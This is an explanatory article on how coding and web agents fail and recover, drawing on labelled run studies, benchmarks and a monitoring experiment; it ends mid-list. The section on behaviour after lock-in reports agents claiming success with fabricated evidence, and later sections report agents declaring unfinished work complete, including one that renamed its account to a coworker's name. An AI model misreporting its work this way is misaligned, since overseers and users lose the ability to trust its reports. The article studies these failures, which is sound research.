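# How coding and web agents fail, and how they recover when failures combine or are new

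## What coding and web agents are, and what counts as error, failure and recovery

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by acting on a computer. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the agent reaches a limit on steps or time. Coding agents mostly run commands and edit files. Web agents click, type and scroll in a browser, and a wider class of computer-use agents does the same across desktop programs. All of these agents fail often, but they also correct some of their own mistakes. Researchers have only begun to measure these recoveries, though they have catalogued the failures at length.

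### The agent loop and the software around the model

One turn of the loop is a step. It consists of the model's reasoning, one action and the observation that comes back, such as the output of a command or a screenshot of a page. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop down formally. Let g be the goal and o₀ the first observation, and let step t add reasoning rₜ, action aₜ and observation oₜ. The record so far is τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and that record:

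aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ)

The record is therefore an input as well as a log. A false statement added at step 4 can affect every later step unless something contradicts or removes it.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed and printed nothing. The agent carried on as though the command had worked and wrote the whole site in the wrong directory. At step 23, git printed an error saying that the directory was not a repository.

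The web example in Duan and colleagues' study ends better. At step 3, an agent using Delta Air Lines' website clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" into the address bar. It noted the problem in its output at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the Delta page and resumed the query.

The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the software around the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software that builds the text the model reads, calls the tools, keeps track of state, and schedules checks and recovery. The scaffold strongly affects results. Zhao and colleagues compared seven models on three scaffolds, using runs from May 2025 onward (newer models have since overtaken all seven). Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks with MiniSWE, a deliberately light scaffold, and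 40% with Terminus2, which gives the model a persistent terminal session.

A scaffold can also fail by itself. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who saw only that answer would attribute the failure to bad reasoning.

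### Fault, error and failure

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. It defines an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

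Fault, error and failure form a chain, but each can occur without leading to the next. A fault may lie dormant for years. An error may stay latent, meaning present but undetected, or the system may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. The chain can also continue from one system to another, because a component's failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It treats an error or malformed result from a tool server as a failure of the server and an external fault for the agent, which may or may not fail as a result.

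Faults are harder to locate in a model than in an ordinary program, where an engineer can usually find the defect in the code. When GPT-5 treats an empty reply as success, nobody can point to the line that caused it, so any explanation of that decision remains a hypothesis. This is probably why several agent studies drop the word "fault" and begin with errors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) drops "error" as well and calls any step without progress a failure.

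| Source | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Cause of an error | Part of the state that may lead to failure | Delivered service departs from correct service |
| Wang and colleagues | Candidate cause of an error | Deviation in state | Violation of the service specification |
| Duan and colleagues | – | Incorrect state that may lead to failure | Deviation from the required service |
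| Zhao and colleagues | – | Problematic step | Final outcome of the run |
| Barke and colleagues | – | – | Any point without progress toward a correct outcome |

Papers also use "fault" in different ways. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sort 385 real-world faults, mostly bugs in the agent software that people wrote, into 34 types. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an ISO standard that defines a fault as a manifestation of an error, reversing the 2004 order. The least confusing usage is close to that of Zhao and colleagues: an error is a wrong step or wrong state inside a run, and a failure is a run that ends without doing what the user asked. Under these definitions, Barke and colleagues' "failures" are errors, and their counts only make sense when read as counts of errors.

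Wang and colleagues specify the user's task by four things: the outcome G that must hold at the end, the conditions I that must stay true throughout, the set A of allowed actions, and a budget B. An agent can reach G and still take an action outside A. A malformed tool call that the agent later corrects is a minor error, but disclosing data without authorisation is a safety failure whatever the final answer. Stopping and handing the task to a person can count as safe termination even though G does not hold.

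Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that, judged from the whole run, determined the failure; it need not be the first error. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The third point is the first visible sign of trouble. In the website run these fall at steps 2, 6 and 23, so the agent had four steps to recover and then worked for 17 more before any sign appeared. Lock-in describes only one run and does not prove that recovery was impossible. A different model might have checked its directory at step 10.

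### Self-recovery, compound failure and novel failure

Self-recovery means that the agent resolves an error in its own later steps, without outside help, as the agent on the Delta site did. Duan and colleagues include recovery through retries and reflection prompts built into the agent. Avižienis and colleagues made much the same distinction between fault tolerance, which a system carries out alone, and maintenance, which needs an external party.

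For each error, Duan and colleagues specify an observable state that would show the obstacle was gone, and they mark recovery at the first step that reaches that state.

An agent can recover from an error without acknowledging it. For example, a shopping agent may have already established that one product is over budget and another fits, yet keep switching between the two pages. The loop ends when the agent selects the product that fits, even though it never says in its output that it was stuck. Recovery in this sense applies to a single error, so an agent can recover from one error and still fail the task because of another.

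Recovery matters so much in long runs because even rare errors add up. If each step is right with probability 0.99, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. To include recovery, Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 or returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has avoided irreversible failure if r = 0, compared with about six in ten if r = 0.25. They chose these probabilities for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents.

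A compound failure involves two or more errors or faults in one run whose effects interact or hide one another. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Sending the question to the right person might have let the agent finish the task, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

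Combined failures closely resemble what the older literature calls "multiple faults", whose errors are present at the same time. Avižienis and colleagues separate independent faults from related ones that share a cause, and they warn that different faults can produce errors that the available checks cannot distinguish. Runs often contain several errors. Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors in 44 failed Magentic-One runs, and 68% of the runs contained at least two. These counts do not show how many of the errors interacted.

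Agent research has no settled definition of "novel failure". A workable definition is a failure of a kind that the agent's training, recovery rules or stored lessons did not cover. For example, a scaffold's rule to retry every timed-out call does not cover a tool that promptly returns a plausible but wrong price. The nearest classical idea is what Avižienis and colleagues call fault assumption coverage. Designers prepare for the faults they expect, and the protection can fall short when different faults occur. Whether a failure is novel therefore depends on what the agent was prepared for, and the same pop-up window may be new to one agent and routine for another. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so an experimenter using one can usually show only that a failure was absent from the rules, lessons or examples that the experimenter supplied.

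### How researchers build a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a list of named, recurring ways that runs go wrong. Most begin with people reading logs. Barke and colleagues describe this procedure in unusual detail. They took it from grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material being studied. Three annotators read failed runs step by step. Wherever a run stopped making progress, they recorded the step, a short description close to the text of the log (an "open code") and a reason. They then went back and identified the earliest error from which the agent did not recover.

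As descriptions accumulated, the annotators merged related ones into broader categories and stopped when new runs showed nothing new. They froze the resulting nine categories, relabelled the earlier runs and applied the scheme to 45 runs from other collections that they had not used to develop it. The 170 runs took 62.5 hours of human work in total.

The material studied affects what a taxonomy can contain. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) had two annotators review successful runs as well as failed ones, to catch errors that the agent later repaired. A taxonomy drawn only from failed runs contains little about such errors. A project's own logs matter too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an early taxonomy for its author's own project left out the failure modes that dominated the project's logs, although public taxonomies covered related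 categories.

To test whether categories mean the same thing to different people, researchers have several annotators label the same runs independently and compute Cohen's kappa. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two people sort 100 runs into "planning" and "execution" errors and agree on 80. If each person uses each label half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

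Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 over three pairs of annotators. That is high, but the 30 runs came from the three settings used to build the taxonomy, so it is weaker evidence of how well the categories fit other settings. Kappa also measures only agreement, and two people with the same guidelines can make the same mistake.

Language models now do part of the labelling. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, though some of it may come from working from the same draft. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, a model writes the open codes, people review the grouping, and a model assigns the final categories. Wang and colleagues had one instance of Claude annotate each run.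 With no second labeller to compare it with, they checked its results against existing human labels.

Even a reliable label may describe only the symptom. "Incorrect verification" describes a failure at the end of a run, where a better check would have caught a false belief. The agent may have picked up that belief thirty steps earlier, from a misread page or another agent's message.

### The test environments, and what a pass rate leaves out

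Much of the evidence on these agents comes from five test environments. Terminal-Bench has 240 tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated command-line environment and tests that determine whether the agent passed. SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project on GitHub and checks its code change against the project's tests. WebArena puts web agents on self-hosted, working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. Online-Mind2Web uses live public websites, whose pages can change between runs. OSWorld tests agents on whole desktop computers, with browsers, office programs and files, and OSWorld-Verified is a revised version.

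The main result reported is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. Terminal-Bench checks only the final state, so errors that the agent made and repaired do not affect the score, though most successful runs contain at least one. Damage outside the tested state, such as a renamed account, may not affect it either. Two agents can therefore have the same pass rate even if one rarely makes errors but never recovers from them, while the other makes errors constantly but usually recovers.

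Models with the same score can also fail for different reasons. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both passed 40% of the tasks with the Terminus2 scaffold. Annotators traced each failed run (roughly 53 for each model) to its decisive error. They attributed 80% of Claude's failures to ignoring, forgetting or misreading information that was already available, compared with 58% of Gemini's. A larger share of Gemini's failures came from missing knowledge or skill, or from obstacles in the environment, and a prompt to check assumptions would do little to prevent those failures.

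## Coding agents: what labelled runs show about causes and recovery

### Earlier studies of recorded runs

Early studies of recorded coding runs compared successes with failures. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) split 120 runs of three agents into 2,822 rounds of thought, action and result, and examined how well each round's parts fitted together. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, Bouzenia and Pradel found mismatches between thought and action in only 0.5–4.8% of steps, but these were strongly associated with failure. Failing runs also repeated the same cycles of actions without adapting them.

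In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) ran three multi-agent frameworks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both 2024 models, on 34 small tasks such as extracting data from a web page. Of 204 runs, 104 failed. They sorted the failures into 19 causes across three phases. Planning causes include breaking the task into the wrong steps. Execution causes include faulty code and missing packages, and response causes include badly formatted answers and reaching the limit on rounds.

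Sorting failures by phase can place a failure in the phase where it ended instead of the one where it began. In one run, the agent's code failed because a column name contained an extra space. The agent then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it reached the limit. Lu and colleagues count this failure under response generation, although it started with a misread column name during execution.

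Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* that failed runs were longer than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, the difference was 18.5% for the scaffold SWE-agent and 82.5% for OpenHands. They suggested that monitoring runs or stopping them early could save computation.

The length of a run is a poor guide to whether it failed. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, with models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

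Both results can be true. Suppose a careful agent takes 30, 40 and 60 steps on an easy, a medium and a hard task, and fails only the hard one. A hasty agent takes 20, 30 and 50 steps and fails the medium and hard ones. Each agent's failures are longer than its successes because harder tasks take more steps. But on the medium task, the only one where the outcomes differ, the successful run is longer.

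An agent's opening steps were more informative. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). The share of steps spent on tests and other checks had a weaker positive correlation with success (0.50). But these correlations cover only 19 agents, and stronger models may both read first and solve more tasks. Each agent also behaved similarly on small and large tasks. The correlations therefore do not show that prompting a weak agent to wait before editing would improve its results.

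Some failures came from misjudging the fix and had little to do with effort or order. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed at most ten changes in one file and that no agent solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in ten they misjudged where in the program, or how broadly, to make the change. In one task, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent edited four files that control displays, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. In another task, the agent wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it.

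Passing runs vary in quality too. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, analysed runs by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. A program then scored every run on how well it matched the map, and on how orderly its sequence of exploring, editing and testing was. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that the study calls them Lucky Passes:

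- In 42, the agent tried one change after another until something passed.
- In 41, it made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject.
- In 19, it made a short fix and never checked it.
- In 15, it took an unusual but valid approach.
- In 5, it explored at length without focus.

The unusual but valid runs are hardly luck, and the number of Lucky Passes depends on the score cut-off. Sahoo and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set, then applied it to a score with different weights. The share of passing runs that were Lucky Passes still differed widely between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of the short, unchecked fixes.

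An agent that passes by trial and error has still recovered, because it corrected its errors, but it can waste many steps. A bout of blind retrying wasted 11.4 steps on average in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in the best runs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) found similar contrasts in 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. On one task that both models passed, Opus 4.6 reached a fix in 10 steps with no failed action, while GLM-5, in a different scaffold, needed 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports, from 143,209 runs, that agents with nearly equal results can work in reproducibly different ways.

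### When runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues asked when each failed run went wrong as well as why. Their July 2026 study covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The runs combine three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Devstral 2.

For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error (t_err), lock-in (t_lock) and the first visible sign of trouble (t_obs). Two intervals follow:

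fix window = t_lock − t_err

observability lag = t_obs − t_lock

The fix window is the number of steps in which the agent could still have recovered, in the annotators' judgment. The observability lag is how long a locked-in error stays hidden. It can be negative because an error message may appear before lock-in.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs had locked in, meaning they were no longer recoverable, by about step 12. Among runs that showed any visible sign of trouble, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median fix window, the time between the decisive error and lock-in, was only one step. This is much less than the five steps between 7 and 12 because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. In 39% of failed runs the decisive error locked in immediately,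 while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

The website run described earlier has a fix window of 4 steps and a lag of 17. At step 2, GPT-5 tried to enter the repository with one line of chained commands. The line was meant to search below the current directory for a folder named `.git`, remove the last part of that folder's path to get the repository's location, and move there. If the search finds nothing, the command that shortens the path returns a single dot, which stands for the current directory, so the move succeeds but the directory stays the same. That would explain why the line printed nothing, just as it would have after reaching the repository.

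At step 6 the agent ran git commands to show the current branch and create a branch called `main`. Both commands normally return an error outside a repository, but the record again shows no output. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in because the agent never questioned its location afterwards. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the site's pages in `/app`, and each step worked as intended. The error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to stage the files.

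Printing the current directory after step 2 would have exposed the error in one step, but the agent had little reason to do so because nothing it had seen contradicted its belief. Waiting for an error message was not enough in this run, and the agent would have had to check an assumption that seemed true.

### Nine causes of decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error one of nine causes, which fall into three groups. In epistemic errors, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it already had or could have checked. Competence errors come from missing knowledge or skill, and environment errors come from outside obstacles.

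| Group | Cause | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | 30.7% | Acts on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment |
| | Specification neglect | 14.9% | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement |
| | Output misreading | 4.4% | Misinterprets output or an error message |
| | Ignored signal | 4.1% | Continues despite evidence against its assumption |
| | Premature action | 3.7% | Acts before a basic check |
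| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | 24.0% | Lacks knowledge of the subject, a tool or a programming interface |
| | Capability limitation | 8.8% | Picks a reasonable strategy but carries it out badly |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | 8.8% | Meets an obstacle outside its control |
| | Other | 0.6% | Fits none of the other causes |

Some causes are hard to tell apart. The website run fits "false premise", because the agent assumed that it was inside the repository, but it also fits "output misreading", because the agent took an empty reply for success. Both causes belong to the epistemic group, so the choice between them does not affect the group totals. The choice between an epistemic and a competence error matters more because it does affect them. An agent that misuses a command may have forgotten the manual page it read ten steps earlier, or may never have understood the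 command. An annotator has to infer which from the text the model wrote.

Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents more often misuse information than lack the ability to do the task, and they recommend that agents check critical assumptions before building on them. That advice fits the data, but the study did not test it. Checking every assumption would use up an agent's budget faster, and the shares do not show which assumptions are worth checking.

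### Detecting failure from the start of a run

Because decisive errors come early, a second model might catch them in time. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Along with each opening, they gave the model only the task's name in one condition, and the name and main requirements in the other.

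When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs from the name alone and 28.8% with the requirements. It warned before lock-in in 3.7–8.7% of failures, and its median lead time was zero, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

Giving the monitor the requirements helped it catch some causes much more than others. The share it caught rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements, which a monitor can hardly detect without being given them, and from 15% to 32% for false premises. For obstacles in the environment, the share barely changed, from 38% to 42%, since error messages reveal these whatever the task is.

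The 82% figure may also overstate the monitor's performance in ordinary use, because it depends on the share of runs that fail. The monitor raised false alarms on 2–3% of early openings from successful runs. If it kept a false-alarm rate of 3% and caught 28.8% of locked-in runs, and one opening in ten came from a locked-in run, it would raise about 29 correct alarms and 27 false ones per 1,000 openings. Nearly half of its alarms would then interrupt a healthy run.

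### What agents do after lock-in, and how recoveries differ

Zhao and colleagues also classified what each failed run mostly consisted of after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
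| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. In these runs, the agent had detected that something was wrong but had misdiagnosed the cause. Each repair could look sensible, but more attempts would not have helped unless the agent had first reconsidered its diagnosis.

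Even among the 610 runs that passed, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. This figure counts runs, not errors, so it does not measure the same thing as the self-recovery rate that Duan and colleagues report for web agents.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts a median of 12. This may be partly because a successful recovery stops as soon as the problem is gone, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or the run reaches its limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort once a recovery runs well past the usual successful length. A cap as low as the median of 5 steps would cut off nearly half of the recoveries that went on to succeed.

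Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that acting on a sign matters more than seeing one.

Timing may explain part of that gap. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In failed runs, agents had a median of one step between the decisive error and lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after lock-in. Some of these agents did ignore warnings, but others, like GPT-5 in the website run, received their first warning after the annotators had stopped counting.

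Fabricated success means that the agent claims a result and supports the claim with false evidence. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, and in 15% it was the main behaviour after lock-in. It began at or after lock-in in 84% of cases, and its median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate because they can no longer succeed. But fabrication could also cause lock-in, because an agent that decides to fake a result stops looking for a real one, and the annotators would then find no recovery after that step. Under either explanation, a claim of success late in a troubled run needs an independent check.

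### How far the labels can be trusted

Because the study has only one run for each combination of model, scaffold and task, it cannot show whether an agent could still have recovered after lock-in. To find out, a researcher could restore a run at its lock-in step and let the agent continue many times. If one continuation in five succeeded, the original failure would look unlucky rather than inevitable. The same doubt applies to the steps the study counts as wasted, since an agent at lock-in cannot predict that its remaining steps will fail.

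Hindsight also affects which errors are labelled decisive. The annotators read the whole of a failed run and picked the error that explained the failure. A wrong assumption labelled decisive in a failed run would be an ordinary error in a run that later passed. This way of labelling may favour early steps, because more of the later trouble can be traced back to an early error. Correcting the decisive error would not necessarily have saved the run, because the agent might have made another.

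The reviewers' agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for the three time points, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. These values are high, but both reviewers worked from the same model-written draft. Labels from annotators who had not seen a draft would be a stronger test.

The choice of runs also limits the results. Zhao and colleagues kept 89 of Terminal-Bench's 240 tasks to compare all systems on the same ones, and left out runs that timed out or did not finish. If agents that loop are more likely to time out, the study understates how common loops are.

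Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, and all seven models date from 2025. Newer models have different weaknesses and probably fail on harder tasks, so their failures could involve more or fewer knowledge gaps. The exact shares therefore may not hold beyond these 21 systems. The ranking of the groups has better support, because epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21.

The effect of the scaffold is less settled. Replacing MiniSWE with Terminus2 raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 27% to 43% but left Qwen3 Coder at 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the difference between scaffolds shrank as models improved, from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Terminal tasks may depend more on how a scaffold handles long-running commands and sessions, but neither study tests that explanation.

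### How newer models respond to failed commands

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models. An agent gets a published research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and has to make the code run. A hidden test then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models attempted 51 of these tasks in the OpenHands scaffold.

Wang, Qian and colleagues sorted the agents' responses to 2,809 failed commands into five labels. "Inspect" means the agent read logs, files or documentation within its next three actions. "Adapt" means it changed the command, a software version or the environment. "Loop" covers unresolved waiting and repeated failure without meaningful change. "Stop" means it gave up or wrote its final report, and "other" includes repeating exactly the same command.

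| Model | Tasks passed | Failed commands | Inspect | Adapt | Loop | Stop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 189 | 72% | 18% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 375 | 47% | 19% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 1,748 | 10% | 13% | 74% | 1% | 1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 192 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 36% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 305 | 46% | 27% | 12% | 13% | 1% |

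After a failed command, agents inspected or adapted 52.9% of the time in successful runs and 36.3% of the time in failed runs. They looped 41.0% of the time in successful runs and 56.9% of the time in failed ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in responses to error signs. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro has a large influence on the percentages above because it produced 62% of all failed commands. Without it, loops make up only 22% of responses.

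Many of Gemini's loops may be waits for slow commands rather than failed repairs. Wang, Qian and colleagues count a command as failed if the shell tool times out before the command finishes. GPT-5.3-Codex set its own time limit on every command, but Gemini did so on only 2%. An agent waiting for a slow but working download can therefore receive the label "loop".

Keyword rules assigned the labels, which show what an agent did after a failed command but not whether it worked. Just listing a folder's contents counts as "inspect". GPT-5.4-Mini inspected or adapted after 73% of its failed commands, more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but passed the fewest tasks.

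The labels alone don't show whether an agent that adapted to an error also repaired its cause. In one task, the code for SILT, a data storage system from 2011, would not compile because it relied on parts of a threading library that no longer exist. Both agents adapted to the error. GPT-5.4-Mini corrected file paths and replaced some outdated names, but it could not supply the missing parts, so it stopped and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired the cause by writing a 52-line file that translated the old library's functions into modern ones. It also changed eight other files, and it passed the task.

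Many runs failed because the agent treated unfinished work as complete. The agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and in 60 of these it reported success. The stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini-3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran a meaningful check in all 32 of the failed runs that they ended themselves, but the check was too weak or had the wrong target. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the code for a paper's method of fine-tuning language models and tested it on a toy model. The test passed, but the paper's experiment needed a package that the agent had not installed.

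These mistaken reports differ from fabricated success because the checks were real, but they still make an agent's own verdict unreliable. Agents ended 161 runs themselves, and 59 of those passed. The agent reported only partial success in one of the 59, so at most 58 reports of success were correct, compared with 60 that were wrong. Reports of partial success were much more reliable as warnings, since 32 of the 33 runs with such reports failed the hidden test.

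## Web agents: what labelled runs show about causes and recovery

### How acting on a page differs from running a command

Web agents often get weaker feedback than agents working in a terminal, where a failed command usually prints an error message. A web agent has to find the right button or field, act on it, and judge from its next view of the page whether the action worked. If a click misses its target, or the site doesn't respond, the page may look unchanged.

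A web agent sees a page as a screenshot, as text from the browser's internal tree of page elements (the document object model, or DOM), or as both. It must then match its intended action to the right element on the page, which researchers call grounding. An agent that correctly decides to sort flights by price may still click the wrong one of two similar menus. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes grounding failures from three other kinds. In an observation failure, the agent gets an incomplete or confusing view of the page. In an execution failure, its action does not take effect. In a decision failure, it chooses the wrong action despite having enough information.

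Site design has a large effect on success. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices and stock. The second version had explicit labels on its controls, product data in a machine-readable format, and extra information such as dates and evidence for product claims. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, all models from 2025, each attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 300 runs. Full success rose from 49.3% on the ordinary shop to 89.3% on the labelled one. Partly correct results fell from 43 to 3, which accounts for two-thirds of the improvement. Because the second shop also gave the agents more information, the experiment does not show how much the labels alone contributed.

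Pages also change while the agent is working. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes several common obstacles. The agent's reference to a button may become invalid when the page redraws, another element may cover the button, or a custom menu may ignore the standard command for choosing an option. As a remedy, it describes a scaffold that returns a specific message, such as "Element not clickable", with a fresh copy of the page. Developers of web agents therefore have to build some of the feedback that a coding agent gets from the shell.

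Agents on live sites also have recurring trouble with pop-up banners and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. *BrowserArena* (2025) identified these problems by using language models to group people's step-by-step comments on agent runs. An agent can get stuck on a CAPTCHA because the parts of the puzzle may not appear as clickable elements in the DOM.

### Taxonomies made for web agents

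*WebSuite* (2024), presented as the first diagnostic benchmark for web agents, tests agents on separate types of web action and on longer tasks that combine them. One early agent, natbot, had difficulty filling in forms, while another, SeeAct, had difficulty clicking links in a list of search results. Such tests can identify a weak skill, but they are less useful for explaining why a particular long run failed. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) found that most evaluations still measured only success at the end of the task.

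Several taxonomies for web agents appeared in 2026, but none has become a common standard. Gan, He and colleagues developed the most detailed one, which has 16 categories, while reviewing runs of GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks (*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, 2026). For each failed run, reviewers looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing within the remaining steps. This is a looser criterion than the one Zhao and colleagues used for terminal runs, where the decisive error had to determine the failure.

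In the best of four settings, GPT-5.5 failed 102 tasks. Common problems included scrolling back and forth, not finishing exploration, answering too early, taking invalid actions and leaving forms incomplete. A second reviewer labelled only some of the runs, so the study offers limited evidence that other people would apply the 16 categories the same way.

Gan and colleagues also measured progress within each run. They divided a task into m subgoals and calculated the share that the agent had verifiably completed after step t:

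P(t) = (subgoals completed after step t) / m

A fall in P(t) means the agent undid something correct, for example by overwriting a valid entry in a form. The first few actions often brought the largest gains, and agents spent more of their later steps on checking, recovery and repeated exploration. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 25 steps, the number of tasks completed barely changed, going from 58 to 57 without written guidance and from 61 to 63 with it.

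*EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives web agents a changing first-person view of a user's surroundings, uses its own five error categories: perception, intent, linking, state control and verification. In a linking error, the agent chooses an item on the website that conflicts with the user's request. Annotators label the earliest error that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. The labels therefore leave out errors that the agent repaired, even if the repair took many steps.

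### Why the shares differ so much

*WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that needs to do little navigation itself. Before any task begins, a program explores each site and builds a map of its pages. The agent then describes the page it wants, and the software finds a match and takes the agent there. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, this agent passed 63.3% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Its developers inspected the failed runs, roughly 300 in number, and sorted them into four types:

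- Execution failure (58.7%): the agent reached the right page but gave a wrong answer, missed a condition or misjudged whether it had finished.
- Annotation or environment error (19.8%): the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous, or the site behaved unexpectedly.
- Retrieval failure (12.4%): the agent chose the wrong page from the map, or found none.
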